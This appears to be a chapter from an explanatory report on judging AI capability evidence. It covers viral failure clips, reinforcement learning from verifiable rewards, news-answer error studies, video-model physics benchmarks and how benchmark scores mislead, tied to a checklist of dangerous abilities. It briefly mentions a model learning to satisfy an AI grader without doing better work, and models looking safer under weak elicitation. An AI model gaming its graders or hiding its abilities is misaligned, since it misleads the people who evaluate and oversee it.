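Karpathy's main example was ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode. People were sharing videos of it fumbling simple questions, such as whether to walk or drive to the car wash, where the car is needed. At the same time, Karpathy wrote, OpenAI's most capable paid model could spend an hour reorganising an entire codebase, or find and exploit security flaws. Readers can use the seven questions to tell the two cases apart.

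| Question | The voice-mode clip | The hour of work in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Model | From the era of GPT-4o | OpenAI's best model for programmers |
| Date | Used in 2026, but with knowledge ending in April 2024 | The latest models of early 2026 |
| Plan | Free | The highest paid plan |
| Reasoning time | A quick spoken reply | Up to an hour |
| Tools | None that the question required | Files and a means of running programs |
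| Safeguards | Probably irrelevant | Relevant to the security work |
| Difficulty | Easy for a person | Hard for most professionals to do in the time |

The first two entries for voice mode come from Willison, who pointed out that people expect the AI they can speak with to be the smartest one. He relied partly on the knowledge cutoff that voice mode gave when asked. Models can be wrong about themselves, so this evidence is only suggestive. The clip shows that in 2026 OpenAI was offering the public a product that failed easy questions, but it is almost no evidence about Codex.

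Impressive stories need the same treatment. TechRadar describes how an OpenAI developer, Thomas Ricouard, used GPT-6.2 to turn street maps and survey data on more than 131,000 buildings into a full-scale Paris that people can walk around in a browser. The journalist tried it and found it very impressive. But Ricouard worked for the company selling the model, used its newest version, and checked the result himself, sending back screenshots to show what needed changing. The project is good evidence of what the model can do with a skilled person guiding it, but much weaker evidence of what it would do alone or how often such projects fail.

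Karpathy's post was an observation from experience, and he didn't measure the size of either group. He isn't an obvious enthusiast, since in October 2025 he expected agents that could work like an employee to be about a decade away. But his argument undermines the second group's impressions as well as the first's. If AI has improved most at programming, programmers are badly placed to judge how good it is at everything else.

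### Why checkable work improves fastest

Karpathy gives two reasons for the uneven progress. The first is a method called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which in his account became a major new stage of training in 2025. The model makes several attempts at a problem and a program checks each one, for instance by running the code it wrote against a set of tests. Training then adjusts the weights so that whatever the model did in the successful attempts becomes more likely. A simple version of one common method scores each attempt against the others in its group:

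advantage = reward for this attempt − average reward for the group

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and two of them pass, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The average reward is 0.25, so each pass has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25, and training shifts the model towards the passes. If all eight fail or all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need a large supply of problems that the model can solve some of the time.

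A model can learn to solve problems without anyone showing it how. Karpathy observes that models trained this way learn to break problems into intermediate steps and go back over their work, which looks to people like reasoning.

He lists three conditions for this kind of practice. The model must be able to start again, make a great many attempts, and receive an automatic reward for each. Programming and mathematics usually meet all three. Essay writing lacks the automatic reward, because no program can check whether an essay is good, and human readers are slow and disagree. A second model could do the grading, but the first might learn to satisfy the grader without writing better essays. The Decoder reported in spring 2026 that nothing concrete had come of the 2025 rumours that OpenAI had a "universal verifier" for every kind of work.

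Money is the other reason. Businesses pay well for technical work, so developers put more of their staff on improving it.

Automatic checks also help an agent after training. Tobias Lütke, who runs the online-shopping company Shopify, had a coding agent look for ways to speed up a program that hundreds of people had been improving for 20 years. According to Willison, the agent ran about 120 experiments in two days and made the program's main work 53% faster. It could discard failed changes because 974 existing tests caught those that broke something, and a timing script measured whether each change made the program faster.

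Karpathy's conditions also apply to the checklist. Breaking into a practice computer system meets all of them, because developers can restore the system from a copy, run thousands of attempts at once, and hide a file whose capture proves success. Parts of AI research do too, because a computer can measure whether a new training method produces a better model. Practising laboratory biology is much slower, because each attempt uses materials and may take days. If Karpathy is right, skill at hacking should improve sooner than hands-on help with weapons, and ordinary users would see very little of that improvement.

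But everyday skills have been improving too. Mynavi News' *ChatGPTに「GPT-6.2」が登場。画像理解やWeb検索、複雑な指示への追従性を強化* (2026) reports that on OpenAI's internal tests, the score for understanding images in chat rose from 47.4% with GPT-6 to 71.7% with GPT-6.2, and the success rate for following complex instructions rose from 62.5% to 78.1%. These are the company's own figures, and following instructions is partly checkable, since one can verify, for example, that a hotel is within the budget. The results are still hard to reconcile with the claim that progress has been confined to code and maths.

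It is still unclear how far skill learned on problems with checkable answers carries over to other work. If it carries over well, programmers are seeing early what everyone else will see later, but if it carries over badly, AI's performance at programming is a poor guide to its performance elsewhere.

### Wrong answers in AI search

Many people have doubts for the more ordinary reason that an AI gave them a wrong answer. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union measured such errors in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025). Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They marked more than 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion.

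The study found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, though not always a factual error. The most common problem was a missing, misleading or incorrect source, which was serious in 31% of answers, and 20% had major problems of accuracy. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of its sourcing. The study tested free products in the middle of 2025, and the companies that run them have since replaced the models.

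OpenAI's later tests suggest that errors have become less common. In August 2026 the company reported that, on financial, medical and legal questions, answers with a factual error were 62% less common with GPT-5.6 Luna than with the earlier GPT-5.5 Instant, and 68% less common with Sol. These are relative reductions, and OpenAI gave no starting rate. The figure for Sol could mean a fall from 30 answers with an error in every 100 to about ten, or from three to about one. The Decoder points out that nobody had verified the figures independently. GPT-6.2 scored 64.5% at its highest reasoning setting on OpenAI's internal version of BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, so it failed more than a third of them.

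Errors like these are good evidence of how reliably a system does ordinary work, so anyone who depends on an AI answer about a medicine or an election should check it. But the same errors are poor evidence of the system's ability, meaning the hardest thing it can do when someone uses it well.

An unreliable system can still be dangerous if the person using it can recognise a success and try again. Suppose a model finds a way into a computer system in one attempt out of five. If the attempts are independent, ten attempts have an 89% chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.8^10), and the attacker will know which one worked. A patient who asks a medical question ten times gains much less if they can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. Unreliability is a bigger obstacle when a plan allows only one try, or when the target notices the first failed attempt and shuts the attacker out.

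### Why easy questions can't separate the models

In its announcement, OpenAI illustrated the difference between GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.6 Sol with a question about cycling across San Francisco after work without getting soaked. Both models answered that the rider would probably stay dry. The older one said more about wind and fog, and OpenAI preferred the newer one for being brief. The answers don't show whether either model can write a working program, because the question didn't require one.

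Suppose a strong model answers an easy question correctly 99% of the time and a weak one 97%. A correct answer then multiplies the odds that you are using the strong model by only about 1.02 (0.99/0.97). If the strong model solves a hard problem 60% of the time and the weak one 5%, a correct answer multiplies the odds by 12.

A wrong answer to the easy question is more informative, since it triples the odds that the answer came from the weak model rather than the strong one (0.03/0.01). This may be why clips of failures are so persuasive, but people share those clips because they show failures. If a million people ask the strong model the question, it will still give about 10,000 wrong answers, and a few of those are enough to fill a social media feed.

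### The dispute over "capability overhang"

*AI for self empowerment* (OpenAI, 2026) argues that most people use only a small part of what OpenAI's models can do. It calls the gap between what AI can do now and the benefit people, firms and countries get from it a *capability overhang*. As evidence, it reports that a typical "power user" uses seven times as much "thinking power" as a typical user. That figure measures how much computing people use, and someone can use a lot without getting much done.

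The technology analyst Benedict Evans gave a less flattering explanation in *How will OpenAI compete?*, quoted in Willison (2026). He argued that ChatGPT can't have changed the lives of people who open it only once or twice a week and have no use for it on most days. He thought talk of a gap was a way to avoid admitting that OpenAI had no clear product-market fit (a product that meets strong demand).

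Evans is right that OpenAI can use the idea of an overhang to explain away any amount of disappointing use, by saying that users haven't caught up. OpenAI therefore needs evidence of ability that doesn't depend on usage. But Evans's own argument is about a product, and a model might be excellent at finding software flaws and still give most people no reason to open an app on an ordinary day. Light use is better evidence against OpenAI's sales forecasts than against its claims about what the models can do.

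Evans also suggested a way to learn more. He thought OpenAI wanted advertising revenue partly so it could give its strongest models to the 90% or more of users who don't pay, in the hope that they would use ChatGPT more. By November 2026 those users were still on Luna, so OpenAI hadn't yet run that experiment. If it does, and people with the best models still find little to do with them, Evans's view of the product will look much stronger. We would learn very little from the result about hacking or weapons, because hardly anyone tries to use a chatbot for those.

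## What image and video generators show, and what they do not

Many people judge AI's progress by the pictures it makes, because flaws such as a sixth finger are easy to see. They may find a photorealistic video alarming or a garbled street sign reassuring. We can't put much weight on either reaction until we know how these tools work and how well they do when tested on more than appearance.

### How diffusion works

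*PVBench* (2026), a test of physical plausibility in generated video, describes diffusion as the approach behind most of the field's rapid progress. In a common version called flow matching, developers take a captioned picture and mix it with random static:

mixture = (1 − t) × picture + t × noise

The mixture is the original picture at t = 0 and pure noise at t = 1. The network receives the mixture, t and the caption, and predicts the difference between the noise and the picture. Training adjusts the weights to make these predictions more accurate at every level of noise.

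To make a new picture, the software starts from pure static and, in each of 40 steps, subtracts a small part of the predicted difference, say a fortieth. Static contains no picture to recover, so the first predictions are a blurred average of everything that would fit the description. The early steps therefore settle the broad layout, and the later ones add detail.

A video is a series of pictures, and most generators remove the noise from all the frames together. Each part of a frame can be generated using information from the other frames, which helps a face or a cup stay the same as it moves. Half a minute of video contains hundreds of frames, so generators usually work on a compressed version, which another network turns back into pixels.

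### From spaghetti to short films

The image generators of 2022 and 2023 often drew hands with too many fingers. A notorious AI-generated clip from 2023 showed the actor Will Smith eating spaghetti while his face and the noodles melted into each other. According to Creative Bloq's *So, what are the best AI video generators*, those attempts were mocked, but AI video now includes photorealistic commercials and short films. By November 2026, sound had become standard and clips usually ran 15 to 30 seconds, according to gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026*. 钛媒体's *价格从“元”降到“分”，AI视频的下半场开打了* reports that Kling 4.0, from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, makes 30-second clips in 4K.

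DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？* reports that people who make videos for a living still complain about AI-generated noodles that look fake as soon as a character lifts them with chopsticks, a lead actor whose face changes between shots, and shop signs in meaningless Chinese characters. *WorldReasonBench* (2026) found generators unreliable when a video had to show exact data. Simpler measures of quality leave little room for improvement, with most leading models scoring above 95% for basic consistency, according to *Evolution of Video Generative Foundations* (2026).

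Realism is a poor measure of general ability because a picture only has to be plausible. Thousands of different sunsets would satisfy someone who asked for one, but a computer program can fail because of a single wrong character. A generator can also produce realistic images by reproducing what is common in its training data. When researchers gave Google's Lumiere model a video of a red pool table, it immediately turned the table green, presumably because most pool tables are green.

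### Do video models understand physics?

That example comes from Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, who built a test called Physics-IQ. They filmed 66 small experiments, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, from three angles and twice over. This gave them 396 videos of eight seconds each. A model receives the first three seconds, or just the last frame of them, and generates the next five. Software then compares the generated clip with the real one, using four measures of where, when and how things move. The simplest is:

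overlap = area that moves in both clips / area that moves in either clip

If the duck stops the dominoes halfway in the real recording but they all fall in the generated clip, the overlap is about 0.5. Two real recordings of the same experiment never match perfectly, so the researchers scored the agreement between them as 100 points.

VideoPoet scored highest of the eight models tested, with 29.5. OpenAI's Sora came last with 10.0, although its videos looked the most real. An AI judge shown a real clip beside one of Sora's identified the fake only 55.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Another model's video looked good in every frame but showed an impossible sequence, in which someone lowered a burning match into a glass of water and a candle appeared from nowhere and caught light.

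Motamed and colleagues showed that a video can look real while getting the physics wrong. They found no significant correlation between realism and physics scores, but they tested only eight models, too few to rule out a moderate one. Sora also lost points for cutting to new shots after being told to keep the camera still, which is more a failure to follow instructions than a failure of physics.

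In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) audited the test and found that more than a third of the written prompts were unclear or wrong. They corrected these, removed stray movements from the real footage and changed the scoring formula. On the revised test, the best of six newer models scored about 35 out of 100. On the original test, the best score among models that saw only a single frame rose from 22.8 in January 2025 to 35.4 in 2026, which is a solid gain but still far from full marks. The six models didn't include Veo, Kling or Seedance, so some generators may do better.

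The audit also shows that a model's score can vary widely with the wording of the prompts and the month of the test. With the original prompts, OpenAI's Sora 2 scored 15.7 on the corrected test in April 2026, and better prompts raised this to 26.5. A single run from October 2025 had scored 40.6 with the original prompts.

Developers also report progress. ByteDance's report *Seedance 2.0* (2026) gives the company's own video model 3.31 out of 5 for physical phenomena, compared with 1.92 for the previous version. Capable models still make basic errors. In *CaliBench* (2026), researchers had Google's Veo 3.1 show a single ball dropping through a board of pegs, but extra balls appeared on the way down.

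### Can video models solve problems?

*Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes a more ambitious claim, that video models are starting to reason. "Zero-shot" means that nobody trained the model for the task. The researchers work at Google DeepMind, which makes Veo. They gave Veo 3 a starting picture and an instruction, such as to slide a red circle through a maze without crossing the walls, and checked the resulting video. They generated 18,384 videos across 62 tasks that they judged by eye and seven that they measured more carefully.

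Veo 3 could outline objects, remove backgrounds, complete symmetrical patterns and solve some mazes. Given ten attempts at each maze, it solved 78% of 5×5 mazes at least once, compared with 14% for Veo 2, which Google had released only months earlier. It did worse than chance on puzzles that required reflecting or rotating an object.

The 78% is less impressive than it sounds because it counts the best of ten attempts. If the attempts were independent and the mazes equally hard, a 14% success rate per attempt would produce it (1 − 0.86^10 ≈ 0.78). A language model also rewrites the prompts before Veo receives them, and it probably supplied some of the answers, such as a Sudoku solution. But Wiedemer and colleagues found that a language model alone couldn't reliably solve the mazes from the picture, so Veo contributed something to solving them.

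Tests in 2026 support the claim that this ability exists but also show its limits. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) scores models on abstract visual puzzles, giving partial credit. People scored 0.974 out of 1, Sora 2 scored 0.546 and Veo 3.1 scored 0.480. The researchers then trained an open model on similar puzzles, which raised its score from 0.371 to 0.685. It improved even on kinds of puzzle it had not been trained on, but using more than about 200,000 training clips brought no further gain.

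*VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests video generators on 27 tasks in realistic scenes. It multiplies a score for reaching the goal by a score for following the rules. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 came first with 51.0 out of 100, and Veo 3.1 scored 32.0. The researchers chose tasks that some models could do and others couldn't, so the scores are better for comparing models than for judging how much of the world they understand. In one failure, a laptop tilted and the cup lying on its lid stayed where it was. In another, a second car appeared halfway through a maze.

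Such good-looking videos go wrong partly because the models have trouble carrying out a solution on screen. Spelling out the full answer in the prompt helped only a little. He and colleagues also examined half-finished videos from four open models. Between steps 10 and 20 of a 40-step process, about a quarter of the videos switched from one wrong solution to another, and none switched from wrong to right. The models mostly settled on an answer early, and the remaining steps made it look better.

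Video generators may do better when they make frames one at a time, so that each new frame builds on finished ones. *ViDecide* (2026) compares this method with making all the frames together. On a puzzle about joining coloured dots, models that worked frame by frame solved 77.9%, while a model trained to make the whole clip at once solved 1.1%. If this holds for other tasks, some of today's failures come from the way generators produce video, and changing the method could remove them fairly quickly. Partial credit can overstate a model's ability. In the same study, the specially trained model that had scored 0.685 fully solved only 11.3% of a set of puzzles with several steps.

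### Convincing fakes

Realistic video could help with the fourth item on the checklist, persuading people and avoiding detection. There is strong evidence that the tools can produce it. Their remaining faults offer little protection, because a forger can send only the best clip. DoNews describes users who spent 100 yuan, about $14, on a handful of test videos, but that price wouldn't stop a criminal gang.

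The evidence connecting fakes to the end of civilisation is much weaker. The tests above measured how videos look and move, not whether people acted on what they saw. Experiments on persuasion by text come closer to measuring that. A fake video of an attack could conceivably start a war, but only if it fooled people who can check it using radar, satellites and telephones. Fakes fit better into the gradual kind of catastrophe that Kasirzadeh describes, in which many smaller harms weaken a society. Evidence for that kind is also the hardest to collect.

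### Simulated worlds for robots

A video generator that responds to actions can serve as a *world model*, a system that predicts what will happen if an agent or robot takes a given action. The robot's software chooses an action, the world model generates the result, and a reward indicates whether the action helped. This could give robots the fast, automatically scored practice that Karpathy credits for much of AI's progress in programming. An AI would need robots that can do unfamiliar physical work, among other things, to survive without people.

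*PVBench* mentions systems of this kind, including Nvidia's Cosmos models and video games that a model generates as the player moves. But a robot that practises in a world where cups don't roll off tilted laptops will learn the wrong lessons. Cosmos3-Nano, a small model built for this purpose, scored 29.1 in the Physics-IQ audit, below three general video generators. It could still be useful, since a simulator for a warehouse robot only needs to be right about boxes and shelves. Wiedemer's team simulated hands manipulating objects but tested no real robots. Simulated worlds are a plausible way to speed up robotics, but there is little evidence yet that they could produce robots able to replace human workers in general.

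### Models that combine text, images and actions

Seedance 2.0 accepts text, pictures, sound and video, but it only makes clips. General models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra can make videos by using tools. DoNews' *AI视频生成没有「终局」* (2026) describes how Claude writes code, finds material, adds a voice and assembles a promotional film, in one case for about $2. It also reports that a video maker, Nate Herk, gave Astra a single open-ended instruction to make a YouTube video about the model's own release. Astra researched the subject, wrote a script, narrated it in a cloned voice, added an artificial presenter and edited the video.

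This matters more for the checklist than a beautiful clip does, because an AI would also need to research, plan and operate software to carry out a long project without direction. But Herk's video is only one demonstration, and we don't know how many attempts fail. The task was also forgiving, since nobody was trying to stop the model and a dull script would still have produced a video.

### How much a single clip should count

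A good generated video is strong evidence that people can fake that kind of scene. It should barely change anyone's estimate of how well AI can hack, help with weapons or do research, because the generator is usually a separate model from the language models that developers test for those abilities.

A bad video should count for just as little. According to DoNews, OpenAI shut down Sora, its best-known video product, for about half a year in 2026. In September, while Sora was offline, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the company's Critical level in cybersecurity. Someone judging OpenAI by Sora's videos that summer would have had no evidence of its progress.

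Physical work is the main exception. If the best generators keep failing at simple physics over several years, that is some evidence that robots won't soon learn general skills in generated worlds, and so that we won't soon have an AI that could manage without people. If the generators start to succeed, a better test will be whether a robot trained in such a world can cook spaghetti in an unfamiliar kitchen.

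## Reading a benchmark score

Researchers compare AI models using *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Every model attempts the same tasks, and its failures count as well as its successes, so a benchmark avoids some of the problems with anecdotes. But a headline score can mislead too. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on a benchmark called ARC-AGI-3 on the same day in September 2026.

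Before relying on a score, a reader should check what the tasks are, how people did on them, which harness and budget the testers used, whether the answers could have leaked into the training data, how many tasks are faulty, and how close the score is to the ceiling.

### What the tasks are

A benchmark's name is a poor guide to what it tests. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of about 2,500 difficult academic questions, mostly with short answers that a program can mark, though its name suggests a final test of intelligence. A model could answer them all and still be unable to run a project for a week.

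FrontierMath consists of several hundred original maths problems. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, Tiers 1–3 run from undergraduate to advanced graduate level and Tier 4 is research level. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The model can run short computer programs before it submits an answer.

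SWE-bench Verified tests programming with 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. For each problem, the model receives a description and the code from before a human programmer fixed it. The model's changes must pass tests that it can't see, some of which check the fix and others that nothing else broke.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small puzzle games without instructions. The player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what the goal is. The score depends partly on how few actions the player needs.

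These tasks are somewhat relevant to the checklist, because much of AI research is programming and a system acting alone would have to cope with unfamiliar situations. But every task has a definite end, nobody is trying to stop the model, and none resembles a months-long project.

### How people did

ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, tested about 500 members of the public and reports that humans can solve 100% of the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. Both figures could be right, because a group of people can solve every game between them even if the typical member doesn't solve them all efficiently. OpenAI published its estimate while explaining a low score of its own, so it had a reason to point out that people find the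 games hard too.

ARC Prize compares how many actions a model takes on each level with the median for people who completed that level. The median excludes people who gave up, so it is probably a higher standard than the typical person would reach. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra took fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels.

Epoch AI estimates that FrontierMath problems would take hours or days for a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics, and few people could work at that level in every branch. A model that solves nearly all of Tier 4 therefore has broader knowledge than almost any single mathematician. It might still be unable to replace one, because mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking.

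### The harness and the budget

Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 came from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the developer built for its own model. It also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and it condenses a long history instead of dropping the oldest parts. ARC Prize ran both at several levels of reasoning effort:

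| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, for $26,098 | 98.6%, for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, for $40,705 | 99.9%, for $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5%, for $38,166 | 98.0%, for $21,298 |
| None | 35.2%, for $49,791 | 96.7%, for $23,457 |

Astra did better with the Provider Adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. It also cost less to run, because it didn't have to work out each game again after every move.

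An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had the same trouble. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped its oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, without changing the model, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

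The scores that spread online, 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points this out, and TNW admits that its own launch coverage also compared the two scores. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large gain for two models released about two months apart. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now labels which harness produced each result.

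Scores from the Standard harness are fairer for comparing companies, but the higher score is usually more relevant for judging danger, because someone who wants to do harm will use the best harness they can get. Testers' efforts to get a model's best performance are called *elicitation*. If they make too little effort, the model will look safer than it is.

Testers can also raise a score by allowing more attempts. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems, or 13%, in each of two runs. Counting every problem solved in either run raises the total to eight, or 17%. As with Veo 3's mazes, the higher figure overstates how often a single attempt will succeed.

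### Leaked answers

A model may do well on a test because the answers were in its training data. Researchers call this *contamination*, and benchmarks that use public material are particularly at risk. SWE-bench Verified takes its problems from open-source projects, and any AI developer can collect those projects' code and later fixes from the web.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a new setting with a particular name, which the task description didn't ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the setting's name and the approximate version of the software that had introduced it.

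OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for up to 15 turns about each task. All three reproduced specific details of some tasks or their fixes. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number. GPT-5 had been given the answers and might have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases and reviewed examples by hand. This is good evidence that all three developers' models had seen some of the tasks, but it doesn't show how many points each model gained as a result.

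FrontierMath's problems are mostly unpublished, but OpenAI funded the benchmark and, according to Epoch AI, has 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems counted here, with their solutions. Epoch AI holds back the other 20. GPT-5 Pro solved five of those 20 (25%) and three of the 28 that OpenAI has (11%), whereas a leak should produce the opposite pattern. Eight solved problems is a small sample, but anyone can repeat this check on later models if Epoch AI publishes the split.

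### Faulty tasks

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and asked other developers to do the same. OpenAI had created this version of SWE-bench in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems and then choosing the best 500. For the new audit, at least six experienced engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of those problems.

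Most of the faults were in the tests. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task asked for an improvement to a program that draws diagrams of code, but its tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the description. A correct solution that used a different name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that nobody had asked for. One description covered a single bug, but its tests also covered two others that the original programmer had fixed at the same time.

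FrontierMath had a similar problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that in January 2026 the organisation found a marking program error on one Tier 4 problem and a mistake in the wording of another. In May, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all the problems. It released the corrected set on 12 June. Of the 50 Tier 4 problems, it had corrected 12 and removed seven, so the faults affected 38% of them.

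These corrections matter when comparing Tier 4 scores over time, because the earlier and later scores are not for the same test. In July 2025 the best models solved about 5% of Tier 4. Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, gives 6.3% for o4-mini, which would be three of 48 problems. In September 2026 the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, that Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected set, or about 42 of 43 problems.

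Most of the rise must be real. The corrections can explain only part of it. Even if no model could have got credit for any of the 19 faulty problems, a perfect model would have scored 62% on the old set, far above 5%. A leak of OpenAI's copies can't explain the rise either, if Epoch AI kept back the same 20 problems. It removed at most seven of those, so at least 13 remained, and Astra can have missed only about one of them.

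Faulty tasks usually make a model look worse than it is, and leaked answers make it look better. SWE-bench Verified had both problems. They don't neatly cancel out, because a model that has memorised the original fix can pass a faulty test that a model without that knowledge would fail.

### The ceiling

The highest score a model can earn honestly on a benchmark is often below 100%, because some of the problems are faulty. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified and found faults in about 82, or 16% of the full set. A model that hasn't seen the answers would score about 84% if it failed all of those and solved the rest. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, so the room for improvement may have been about three points rather than 19. A model that scored well above 84% would probably have seen some of the answers.

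A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. QbitAI reports that Epoch AI declared FrontierMath Tier 4 saturated after Astra's score. ARC-AGI-3 is saturated with the Provider Adapter harness, but it can still separate models with the Standard harness.

When a benchmark saturates, researchers usually replace it with a harder one. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic programming tasks. The best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited that benchmark too.

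### Joining benchmarks into one index

If each benchmark lasts only a year or two, no single one can show progress over a longer period. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index addresses this by putting models and benchmarks on one scale. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) and resembles how examiners compare students who sat different exams. Suppose one model takes tests A and B, and another takes B and C. Their results on B show which model is stronger, so researchers can estimate how hard A is compared with C even though neither model took both.

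The formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is its slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

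The data fix only the relative positions of models and benchmarks, so the researchers had to choose where the scale starts. They gave WinoGrande, an old and fairly easy test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4 then has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, has 2.65. The formula predicts these scores on WinoGrande:

GPT-4: 1 / (1 + e^(−1.60)) ≈ 83%

GPT-5: 1 / (1 + e^(−2.65)) ≈ 93%

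On WinoGrande, GPT-5 scores only ten points higher than GPT-4, after more than two years of progress. On an imaginary benchmark with the same slope but a difficulty of 2, GPT-4 would score 40% and GPT-5 66%. The difference in ability is the same in both cases, but it is easier to see on the harder test.

The published index uses larger numbers than the original scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those two models are 0.84 apart on the original scale, so one original unit is about 24 points on the index.

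Ho and colleagues found that the best models had improved by 0.55 units a year, or about 13 points on the published scale. Epoch AI later reported similar figures. It puts growth since September 2024 at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't use extended reasoning. Its separate analysis gives about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards.

The growth rate is more certain than the claim that it suddenly increased. Ho and colleagues also found that the pace of progress nearly doubled in 2024. But when they tested their method on simulated data with no change of pace, it still reported one 38% of the time on average. Still, reasoning models are a plausible cause of such a change, and they appeared at about the right time.

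The index can't reliably rank models with close scores either. In Epoch AI's table, Claude Fable 5 has 162.5 points, Claude Opus 5 has 161.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol has 161.1. The 90% interval for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which includes the other two scores, so these figures don't show that it is the best of the three.

A single number also hides a model's particular strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academics report AI capabilities, notes that the index takes each model's best result on a benchmark across different settings. The index therefore describes a model at its best more than in ordinary use.

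The size of a point has no meaning by itself. Epoch AI's *FAQ* compares the index to an IQ test and warns that other things we care about may not rise in step with it. A model with 160 points isn't 7% more capable than one with 150, and no score on the index corresponds to the ability to end civilisation.

### Do benchmarks reward what is easy to score?

A common objection to all of this evidence is that researchers build benchmarks from tasks that are easy to mark. FrontierMath needs problems with checkable answers, SWE-bench needs automatic tests, and ARC-AGI-3 needs games with fixed rules. Much human work, such as settling a dispute between colleagues, has none of these.

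Karpathy's account of training strengthens the objection. If models improve fastest where a program can check their work, then developers are improving the same abilities that benchmarks measure. Combining 38 benchmarks doesn't remove this bias if most of them share it. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and that benchmarks are often unrealistic.

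They did test a narrower version of the objection, that developers improve scores on well-known benchmarks without improving much else. They compared benchmarks that AI companies had reported in their own publicity with benchmarks the companies hadn't reported. Models seemed 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, which is equivalent to two or three months of progress and could easily have arisen by chance. So it's unlikely that most of the index's growth comes from developers training for well-known benchmarks. But both groups are scored automatically, so we can learn little from the comparison about work that a program can't mark.

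Testers can pay people to mark the results. OpenAI points to its GDPval benchmark, for which professionals write the tasks in private and trained reviewers grade each result as a whole. This takes far more time and money, so most benchmarks aren't made this way.

The objection matters more for some items on the checklist than for others. Success at hacking and in parts of AI research is easy to check, so benchmarks may be a reasonable guide to those abilities. They are a much worse guide to whether an AI could persuade people to take risks for it, carry out delicate laboratory work or keep control of a factory.

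### What rapid saturation shows

Epoch AI says that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Steady progress can produce this pattern, though people often take it as a sign that progress is speeding up. Epoch AI gives two benchmarks the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 more points on the index to raise its expected score from 20% to 80%. On the original ARC-AGI puzzles, with a slope of 0.21, it needs about 13. At 14 points a year, the first rise takes two and a half years and the second takes 11 months, so the same steady progress would look gradual on WeirdML and sudden on ARC-AGI.

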